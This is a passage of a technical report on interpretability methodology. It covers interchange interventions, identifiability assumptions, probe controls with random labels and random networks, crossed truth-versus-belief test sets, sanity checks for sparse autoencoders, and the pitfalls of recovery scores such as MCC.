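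The carry variable is a more troubling case, because a benchmark had proposed it as a plausible part of how Llama 3.1 8B adds. Using the same type of map, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace in which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing that subspace only reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. With their maps, the researchers could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten. The model may still compute a carry somewhere, but the successful swaps are poor evidence that it does so in this subspace.

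### When several causes are each sufficient

The drop in accuracy may also be small because the model has a second way to compute the carry. In 2024, Mueller argued that methods based on counterfactual changes tend to miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. For example, two components might each record whether a statement is true, with the model answering "true" if at least one of them records that it is.

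| Base and source | Patch either component alone | Patch both |
|---|---|---|
| True base, false source | Answer stays "true" | Answer becomes "false" |
| False base, true source | Answer becomes "true" | Answer becomes "true" |

If the base is true, a researcher who patches the two components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the base is false, two researchers who study different components can each correctly show that theirs is sufficient, although neither component is the only place where the model represents truth. Backup components make the problem worse, because removing a component that the model normally uses may hardly affect the output. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some later parts of a language model become active only when an earlier part is removed.

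Patching components together can reveal some of this redundancy. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how much patching one place in the network adds to the effect of patching another region of the same layer. In the table's first row, patching either component alone has no effect, but patching it after the other has the full effect. Testing pairs would still miss three interchangeable components. Since n components have 2ⁿ possible combinations, an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible in networks larger than those of Méloux and colleagues.

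### Ruling out more explanations

Other interventions can eliminate explanations that pass single swaps. In the addition example, one could insert both the carry from 18 + 11 and the final digit from 35 + 48 into the run on 27 + 64. The proposed algorithm predicts 83. A mapping that works for each variable separately may fail here if its two locations interfere with each other. Removing the proposed subspace tests whether the model depends on it, if the researcher also looks for backups. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also recommend examining the outputs across the whole subspace. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, they found that singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. For the false gender rule, the direction separating the inputs was perpendicular to the direction separating the outputs.

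A wider set of inputs helps if it includes cases on which the remaining explanations disagree. An average IIA can hide such cases. A score of 90 per cent could come from an algorithm that works on every sum below 100 and fails on every larger one, if a tenth of the test pairs involve larger sums. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into regions where an interpretation predicts the results of swaps well and regions where it does not. The difference between the regions can suggest a better algorithm. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure recovered an algorithm from scratch.

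Restricting the alignment map excludes explanations in which the map, rather than the network, does most of the computation. The restriction is an identifying assumption about how the network encodes its variables, so researchers should choose it before they see which map scores best. Running the same search on an untrained network can show whether the chosen maps are too flexible. The invented gender rule is another control, because a method that finds a rule there is no reason to expect in the model could find a more plausible one in the same way.

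## How can an identifiability assumption be tested?

The identifying assumptions include independence, sparsity and the other conditions in earlier sections, as well as fixing the form of an alignment map before the search begins. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that identifiability theory is useful in practice because it specifies which assumption to verify and what failure to expect if that assumption is false. Data can contradict some of these assumptions, but agreement with the data seldom verifies one.

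### Which assumptions can data refute?

An identifiability assumption can be tested by checking for an observable pattern that it implies. If the pattern is absent, either the assumption is false or another condition used to derive the pattern does not hold, such as having enough data or a fully trained network. If the pattern is present, that rules out only the rival assumptions that imply its absence. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for the assumption if it would probably appear under the rivals too. For example, if the pattern always appears under the assumption and appears nine times in ten under a rival, observing it multiplies the odds of the assumption against that rival by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

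Some conditions are easy to refute. The auxiliary-variable theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires 201 contexts for a hundred Gaussian concepts whose means and variances both change across contexts. A researcher with only fifty sources of text can tell by counting them that the guarantee does not apply.

Researchers can check near-isometry only in part. Nelson and colleagues could bound the distortion in their small autoencoders from the design. Each of the decoder's three layers had orthogonal weights and an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by α, so the bi-Lipschitz constant was at most 1/α³, or about 1.37 for α = 0.9. Researchers have no such convenient bound for a language model, but they can measure how much the network stretches small distances around a sample of activations. Finding a factor of 1.5 would refute the claim that no factor exceeds 1.1, but finding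 only factors below 1.1 wouldn't prove it, because the sample could miss larger ones.

Other assumptions cannot be tested without knowing the true latent variables. A contrastive network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of one input, such as two crops of a photograph, and different activations to unrelated inputs. According to Nelson and colleagues, a 2021 theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues shows that such networks recover the latent variables up to a rigid map under an isotropy condition. This condition roughly means that the alterations scatter the latent variables equally in all directions. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate it in practice without the true variables. For example, if cropping changes an object's position twice as much as its size, measuring position in units twice as long makes the scatter equal but leaves the photographs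 unchanged.

### A catalogue of tests

The table lists procedures that apply to many of the assumptions in this report. In each row, "pass" means the outcome the researcher hopes for.

| Procedure | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What a pass permits | What a failure permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds and align | The runs agree no better than runs with mismatched inputs | Average distance on held-out inputs after the best allowed map | The representation is reproducible up to that map on such inputs | Some condition does not hold, perhaps only complete training |
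| Check that concepts vary separately | One concept never changes without the other, apart from labelling errors | Number of cases in which only one changes | The data could separate the two | Treat them as one block |
| Test independence | The components are independent | Correlation between their squares, for example | Mixtures that would show this dependence are excluded | The components do not meet ICA's assumption |
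| Test non-Gaussianity | A component is Gaussian | Excess kurtosis, for example | ICA's axes are determined if at most one component is Gaussian | Some axes may be arbitrary |
| Hold out combinations | Results are the same on new combinations | Difference in accuracy or error | The feature carries over to those combinations | The feature depends on the combination |
| Use random labels | The probe does no better on real labels than on random ones | Difference in accuracy | The probe's own capacity does not explain the score | The probe may have memorised its labels |
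| Use random networks | Training does not improve the score | Rank of the trained network among random ones | Training contributed to the score | The score is not evidence of learned structure |

In tests of independence and held-out combinations, the null hypothesis is that the assumption holds, so a small sample makes these tests easy to pass. A researcher who tests independence on fifty inputs and finds no dependence has learned very little. Researchers using these tests need to state how large a violation their sample could have detected. Passing the other tests requires rejecting the null, so a small sample makes them harder to pass.

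When a network is retrained and a linear map is fitted to align the two runs, the map can fit well even if the runs have nothing in common. In 768 dimensions, a linear map can send any 768 linearly independent activations exactly to any other 768 vectors, so an alignment fitted to 700 inputs could be perfect for two unrelated networks. The researcher therefore needs many more inputs than dimensions, and a separate set for measuring the error. To estimate the error expected by chance, the researcher can pair each activation from one run with the activation for a different input in the other run, refit the map, and repeat. As earlier sections showed, even a clear pass supports only statistical identifiability.

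One assumption is that the concepts vary separately in the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that we cannot test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without settings in which one changes and the other does not. Labelling errors can make two concepts appear to vary separately when they do not. If 2 per cent of belief labels are wrong, 10,000 statements will include about 200 apparent disagreements between truth and belief even if the two always agree. A sample can also miss rare disagreements. If a share p of cases are disagreements, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when p exceeds roughly 3/n. A thousand cases with no disagreement are thus compatible with a rate of 0.3 per cent. Researchers can also check for separate variation only among concepts they have thought to label.

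**Independence and non-Gaussianity.** ICA makes its components uncorrelated, so an ordinary correlation tells us nothing about whether they are independent. Correlations between squares can. In the earlier example, truth c1 and belief c2 are each +1 or −1 and usually agree, and a common version of ICA returns their sum and difference. But

(c1 + c2)² + (c1 − c2)² = 2c1² + 2c2² = 4,

so whenever one square is large the other is small, and their correlation is exactly −1. This refutes independence without any labels. For real components, the researcher can shuffle one component across inputs, which destroys any dependence, and compare the observed correlation with the shuffled ones.

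To test whether a component is Gaussian, one can scale it to mean 0 and variance 1, average its fourth power and subtract 3. This gives the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian. With 10,000 independent activations, its standard error is about √(24/10,000), or 0.05, so a value beyond ±0.1 is evidence against a Gaussian. ICA searches for directions that look non-Gaussian, so this test should use activations that ICA was not fitted to. The number of tests also matters, because a hundred components form 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of these would fail an independence test at the 5 per cent level by chance.

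Components can pass both tests without being concepts. If the map from concepts to activations is linear, the true concepts may still depend on one another. If the map is nonlinear, the components may be independent of one another even though each mixes several concepts, as in the Darmois construction.

**Held-out combinations.** Suppose each concept adds its own direction to the activation, whatever the value of the other. The average activation for true statements that people disbelieve should then equal

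(true and believed) + (false and disbelieved) − (false and believed),

where each term is the average activation for that group. The researcher can compute this prediction without using the held-out group, then compare its distance from the real average with the distance between two random halves of that group, allowing for sampling error in the other three averages. A large discrepancy means that truth and belief interact at this layer.

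A probe trained on the three groups above can still mislabel the fourth, true statements that people disbelieve. It could learn the rule "true and commonly believed", which gives the correct truth label in the first three groups but not in the fourth. A linear probe with an offset can implement this rule, for example as c1 + c2 − 1. A test set for telling truth from belief therefore needs both true statements that people disbelieve and false statements that people believe.

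### A crossed test set for truth and common belief

A probe that scores 97 per cent on statements for which truth and belief agree 95 per cent of the time could score anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent on the disagreements, as calculated earlier. A researcher can measure that accuracy directly with a crossed test set, which covers all four combinations of truth and belief. It could contain 100 true statements that most people disbelieve, such as "bananas are berries", 100 false ones that most people believe, such as "bats are blind", and 200 on which truth and belief agree, some true and some false. Reference works can supply the truth labels, but the belief labels need a survey.

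Each reading of the probe predicts a different pattern of accuracy, measured against the truth labels.

| What the probe reads | True but disbelieved (100) | False but believed (100) | All 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common belief | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True and believed | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| True or believed | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Truth and belief equally, plus noise | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

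The first four readings predict perfect accuracy where truth and belief agree, and the last predicts nearly perfect accuracy there if the noise is small. Where truth and belief disagree, overall accuracy can distinguish the truth reading from the belief reading, but distinguishing the last three readings requires reporting accuracy separately for the two groups of disagreements.

Two hundred cases give a usably precise estimate of a probe's accuracy. If the true accuracy is p and the cases are independent, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5 and n = 200, this is √(0.25/200) = 0.0354. About 95 per cent of observed values fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0354 = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 50 per cent is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 43 to 57 per cent. The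 margin is about 4 points at 90 per cent accuracy, and about 10 points at 50 per cent accuracy in a group of 100 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Paraphrases do not count as independent cases. If the 200 statements were 40 facts in five wordings each, and the probe always gave the same result for all five wordings of a fact, the effective sample size would be 40 and the margin of error at 50 per cent would grow to about 15 points.

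Suppose the probe is 90 per cent accurate in both groups. This rules out belief, and both of the combined rules, as the whole explanation, but it does not show that the probe ignores belief. A probe with weights of 2 on truth and 1 on belief would be 100 per cent accurate without noise. The probe's numerical scores contain more information than its yes-or-no answers. With equal groups, half the difference between the average scores for true and false statements gives the weight on truth, and half the difference between the average scores for believed and disbelieved statements gives the weight on belief.

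A third concept could still explain the result. For example, expert opinion probably matches truth on almost all of these statements. Separating the two would require statements that experts get wrong, and covering every combination of k yes-or-no concepts requires 2ᵏ groups of statements. Topic and style also have to be similar across groups, or the probe might pass by recognising a topic such as botany.

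### Random labels

The standard control for a probe comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A flexible probe could succeed by memorising each word's usual label. The control task therefore assigns each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

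Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, were not selective. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. The control could also change a conclusion about the model. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but those on its second layer were substantially more selective, so which layer represents parts of speech better could not be determined from accuracy alone. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring instead the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

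Low accuracy on the control task is a sign of a good probe only if the representation contains nothing that helps with random labels, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, and in this control the word determines the label. The paper's probe trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to produce the label. It reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

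Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

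*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, ten times for each of three model seeds. On a parity-tracking task, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent, so the real probes were clearly not memorising noise.

If truth and belief always agree in the data, a probe that reads either one can be highly selective. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the representation encodes truth rather than belief, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. The control rules out memorisation, but only the crossed test set rules out the possibility that the probe is reading belief.

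### Random networks

Random labels test the probe. To test whether a result depends on training, researchers can run the same method on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others had random embeddings too. In a separate control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

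To score an SAE, a language model read examples of text that activated each of 100 sampled entries and wrote a description of each entry. It then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a piece of text. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

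This is probably due in large part to the fact that a random network still gives the same token similar activations wherever it occurs. An entry that responds only to the token "Paris" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about Paris. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each entry's activity spreads across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while entries from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. This measure did distinguish trained from random models, so the result is stronger evidence against the description score than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned.

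Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. One baseline freezes the dictionary directions at their random starting values, another freezes the encoder weights, and a third, "soft-frozen" baseline lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. On activations from trained language models, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs.

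| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These measures are evidently poor tests of whether an SAE has learned the right directions. But the soft-frozen baseline can still learn a good deal. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, but moving it until its cosine similarity with its starting value drops to 0.8 can raise its similarity with the concept to about √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The fully frozen baselines are therefore the cleaner comparison.

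### Dead salmon and statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem with a deeper cause. Many explanations of a neural network fit the evidence equally well, so correcting for multiple tests, which was enough for the salmon, cannot determine which explanation is right.

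Their minimal example is a version of BERT with random weights. From its activations on 300 film reviews, a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. As a remedy, they propose running the same analysis on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one)/(B + 1).

They tested this on BERT with 20 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, the difference from random networks was significant only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. The final layers of the trained model still predicted the locations of places better than those of the randomised versions.

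With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network passes at the 5 per cent level only if it beats all 20. A simple correction for testing BERT's twelve layers would require p below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Without a correction for multiple tests, the findings for individual layers are less secure than they look.

The sentiment test fails to show that training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. The activations may still carry information about sentiment, since even a random network passes on traces of words such as "awful", which a probe can use. Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such artefacts a very low bar.

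More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies a distribution of causal questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest average error over the questions, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation, up to accepted relabellings, achieves that error. Studies should then report the set of explanations that remain plausible instead of a single explanation. For a probe that might read truth or belief, the set would contain both until the questions included statements for which truth and belief differ.

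Ordinary error bars can miss this uncertainty. The earlier probe followed belief because of a penalty on large weights. If a researcher resampled the statements and refitted it a thousand times, the probes would be nearly identical. The interval around their weights would be narrow because it would reflect only which statements were sampled. To represent the ambiguity, the researcher has to compare different probes that fit equally well.

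### Guarantees for neuron explanations

Some of the uncertainty that Méloux and colleagues want reported does have exact bounds. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study methods that compare a neuron with a list of candidate concepts and choose the best match. Their experiments use image models, but the framework also covers SAE entries and probe directions. They assume that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution and that the list is finite. If the measure of similarity is accuracy and the list has |C| concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

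r = √(ln(2|C|/δ)/(2n))

of its true value. For one concept, 200 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 9.6 percentage points. The crossed test set had a margin of 7 points, but that used an approximation, whereas this bound holds for any sample size. With 1,000 candidate concepts, r grows to 16.3 points. The chosen concept could then be up to 2r, or about 33 points, less accurate than the best one on the list. Bringing r down to 5 points would take about 2,100 inputs.

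Some measures require far more data when a concept is rare. For AUROC, the bound is the one for accuracy divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If one input in a thousand contains it, the AUROC bound is about 32 times as wide.

Yan and colleagues also measure stability. They resample the inputs 100 times, choose a concept for the neuron each time, and report the smallest set of concepts that covers at least 95 of the 100 choices. The fewer concepts in this set, the more stable the explanation. On a standard image classifier, one common method gave more stable and more concrete concepts than another, which gave abstract concepts such as "bibliographic".

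They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the desired concept, provided that the concept is on the list and its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by some gap Δ > 0. The requirement that Δ be positive is an identifying assumption, and it fails if truth and belief agree on every input in the distribution, because Δ is then zero. The stated probability also calls for some caution, because the proof appears to treat the 100 runs as independent, although they all resample the same inputs.

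### How wrong could an untestable assumption be?

When data cannot test an assumption, a researcher can still calculate how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Econometricians call this sensitivity analysis. The researcher chooses a number that measures the violation, calculates the result for each value of that number, and reports the value at which the conclusion no longer holds.

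One assumption behind the crossed test set is that no unlabelled concept explains the probe's success. On the 200 disagreement cases, which were chosen to separate truth from belief, a probe that read only such a concept would score the share of cases where the concept matches truth. If the real probe scores 90 per cent, with a margin of about 4 points, an unlabelled concept could explain the score by itself only if it matched truth on roughly 86 to 94 per cent of these cases. This probably rules out a preference for long words, but not expert opinion, which could easily match truth that often.

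A similar calculation works for labelling errors. Suppose the probe scores 80 per cent on the disagreements, but the survey was wrong about belief for a share e of them, so that truth and belief agree there. In the worst case, the probe is right on all the mislabelled statements, and its accuracy on the real disagreements is (0.8 − e)/(1 − e). This is 78 per cent if e is 0.1 and 70 per cent if e is one third, and it falls to 50 per cent only if e is 0.6. It is therefore much safer to claim that the probe does better than chance on the disagreements than to claim that its accuracy there is close to 80 per cent.

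The same approach works for claims about geometry, which depend on assumptions such as isotropy or near-isometry. Suppose two concept directions are perpendicular in the activations, and the researcher wants to conclude that they are also perpendicular in the latent variables. Let r now be the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which a linear map from activations to latent variables stretches distances. In the worst case, the cosine between the two directions after the map is

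(r² − 1)/(r² + 1).

| Stretching ratio r | Largest possible cosine | Smallest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 85° |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 67° |
| 2 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 4 | 0.88 | 28° |

The last row is the worst case that the map diag(2, 0.5) produced in an earlier example. A claim that the true angle is at least 80 degrees holds for any r up to about 1.19. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the two directions lie where the stretching distorts the angle between them most, but it shows how much the claim depends on an untested assumption. To know how large r is, readers need other evidence, such as results from networks trained on data whose latent variables are known.

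## What happens when recovery is checked against known concepts?

Researchers can check structural identifiability only where they know the variables that generated the data. When those variables are unknown, researchers often compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between features from two training runs. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) does this for photographs, and Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do it in every such case. A high score between runs supports only statistical identifiability, so readers of a published MCC need to check what the features were compared with.

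Researchers obtain known concepts in three main ways. They can generate text from chosen concept values, so that the labels are correct, and then run a real language model on it. They can simulate activations by adding up feature directions they generated themselves. Or they can build a physical apparatus, set its controls and record its instruments' measurements.

Simulated data often suit the method being tested. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) tests its approximate recovery theorem on data constructed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Such a test can expose a mistake in the proof or the code, but it provides no evidence that the assumptions hold for other data.

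### Four concepts in generated text

Mueller, Lee and colleagues wrote a grammar that assembles sentences at random and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. To make two concepts harder to separate, they oversampled positive sentences about science, raising the correlation between the two values in steps from 0 to 1. They kept the two values uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that merged science with positive sentiment would score badly.

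They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and compared linear probes with four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE): ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (which learn from differences between activations) and SpADE. A SpADE entry responds to the activation's distance from a learned point, so it can capture some concepts that no flat boundary isolates. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and at chance on the others, so the concepts were linearly readable and missing information can't explain low SAE scores.

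Probes had the highest MCC until the training correlation reached 0.9, when their MCC dropped sharply. The MCC of both probes and SpADE was steady up to a correlation of 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders and TopK SAEs were generally the best unsupervised methods, and the MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed level up to the highest correlation. Public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. The results were similar when the past tense and the passive voice were correlated instead, except that the public SAEs were much better at detecting the past tense.

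Mueller and colleagues' experiment does not meet the conditions of the theory behind sparse shift autoencoders, although they describe the method's steady result as what the theory predicts. The proof requires concepts that change by continuously varying amounts, but all four concepts in the experiment are categories. The researchers also paired sentences at random. With each concept's values evenly distributed, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average (1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4), so the changes are not especially sparse.

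The two values may also not always occur together, even at the highest setting. Mueller and colleagues describe sampling sentiment evenly in the domains other than science. If they also did so at the highest setting, the training data still contained positive sentences about news and fantasy, which would help to separate the two values. They acknowledge that no method can separate two values that always occur together.

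### Is each feature about one concept, and each concept in one feature?

Even the better SAEs had an MCC well short of 1. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues used four scores from a framework that Eastwood and colleagues published in 2023. A classifier first estimates how important each feature is for predicting each concept. Disentanglement and completeness are then calculated from the entropy H of these importances, which is 0 if all the importance is in one place and, after scaling, 1 if it is spread evenly:

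disentanglement of a feature = 1 − H(its importance across concepts),

completeness of a concept = 1 − H(the importance of all features for it).

Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the features. Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier predicts the concepts as well as a more flexible one does.

Suppose three features have these importances:

| | Truth | Sentiment |
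|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each feature helps to predict only one concept, so disentanglement is 1 for every feature. Completeness is also 1 for sentiment, but it is 1 − log 2/log 3, or about 0.37, for truth, because truth is split between two features.

Mueller and colleagues relate perfect scores to the classes of transformation that identifiability theory uses.

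| Scores equal to 1 | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Informativeness and explicitness | An invertible linear map |
| Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness | Order and a separate transformation of each coordinate |
| All four | Order and sign |

The units of each coordinate probably remain open in the last row too, since a classifier can usually adjust to them.

All the SAE types scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but most concepts were spread over many features. The SAEs had therefore roughly recovered the concepts up to a linear map. Probes restricted to a limited number of SAE entries generally needed about ten before their performance levelled off, though with ReLU SAEs performance was still rising at 50 entries.

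Completeness also depends on the size of the dictionary. A concept spread evenly over ten features scores 1 − log 10/log 4096 = 0.72 in a dictionary of 4,096 features, but only 0.23 in a dictionary of 20. Two SAEs of different sizes can therefore split a concept the same way and get very different scores.

### Steering one concept changes others

High disentanglement might suggest that steering a feature will change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer measured the change in the log odds of all eleven values. They calculated

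selectivity = |change in the intended value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

Independence has the same numerator, but its denominator adds up the effects that the features for other concepts have on the intended value. Either score is 1 when the intended effect equals the sum of the unintended effects, and neither has an upper limit. The table gives the average for each SAE, with the best single result in brackets.

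| SAE | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
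| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1, so the unintended effects together usually outweigh the intended one. However, they are summed over seven to nine other values. With eight, a selectivity of 0.29 means that an unintended effect averages about 43 per cent of the intended effect, and a selectivity of 0.84 means about 15 per cent. TopK's features on Pythia were therefore fairly selective, but those of the ReLU SAEs were not. A higher training correlation did not consistently make steering worse. The comparison with sparse shift autoencoders is less reliable, because they were trained on the last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer.

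Choosing the wrong features does not explain the result. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with the features that had the greatest estimated influence on the output. The effects were larger but slightly less selective. The strength of the intervention may explain part of the result, since setting features to five times their highest normal value could push the model into states it never otherwise reaches.

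At a more basic level, disentanglement doesn't guarantee selective steering because it depends on when an SAE entry is active, which the encoder determines, whereas steering adds the entry's decoder direction to the activation. Later layers may respond to that direction in several ways.

### Effects that add up can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table. The features therefore hardly interacted, even though each affected several concepts.

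| Feature steered | Change in log odds of "positive" | Change in log odds of "science" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +3 | +2 |
| Science | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +6 |

The effects add exactly, but steering either feature changes both concepts. If the vector a gives the steering strength of each feature, the changes in the concepts are Ma, where the matrix M contains the effects of steering each feature separately. The effects add for any M, but steering is selective only if the off-diagonal entries of M are close to zero.

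Additivity could still be useful because it makes side effects predictable. If effects also scale with steering strength in both directions, a researcher could steer "positive" at 0.4 of its original strength and "science" at −0.2. This would raise the log odds of "positive" by 1 and leave "science" unchanged.

For sparse shift autoencoders, the additivity probably follows from the experimental setup and is not an empirical finding. These autoencoders were trained at the last layer, where the probe also takes its input. If the researchers steered there too, they added two vectors to the probe's input, and a linear probe's scores then have to add. For the other SAEs, several nonlinear layers lie between the steering and the probe, so additivity could have failed.

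### How a recovery score can mislead

Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hsu and colleagues for known shortcomings of the MCC. That paper proposed an alternative, InfoMEC, but the MCC remains the usual choice. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied mainly on the MCC, nine on R² and two on disentanglement and its companion scores. To test these scores, they calculated features directly from known concepts, without training a network, so that any error would come from the scoring method itself.

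Correlated concepts can make mixed features look separate. Suppose truth t and sentiment s have equal variance and correlation ρ, and the learned features are 3t + 2s and 2t + 3s. The correlation between each feature and its best-matching concept is

(3 + 2ρ)/√(13 + 12ρ).

| Correlation between truth and sentiment | MCC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |

The features are the same mixtures in every row. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the MCC of linearly mixed features approaches 1 as the correlation between concepts approaches 1. A feature such as t − s is an exception, because its weights cancel. In their experiments, mixed features scored up to 0.97. Mueller and colleagues avoided this inflation by measuring the MCC on test data in which the concepts were uncorrelated. R² does not depend on the correlation in this way, but it cannot distinguish mixed features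 from separate ones.

They found several other misleading scores.

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| One of ten concepts recovered, the rest lost | MCC of 1 |
| Pure noise, with half as many features as inputs | MCC of 0.83 |
| Each concept fully recoverable, but only from several features together | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of features per concept rises from 2 to 10 |
| Linear mixtures of all concepts | Disentanglement rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features per concept rises from 1.5 to 10 |

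The first of these faults comes from the one-to-one pairing that Joshi, Saulus and colleagues use, in which concepts without a partner are left out of the score. Mueller and colleagues instead average over all concepts, which would give a score of about 0.1 if the concepts are independent.

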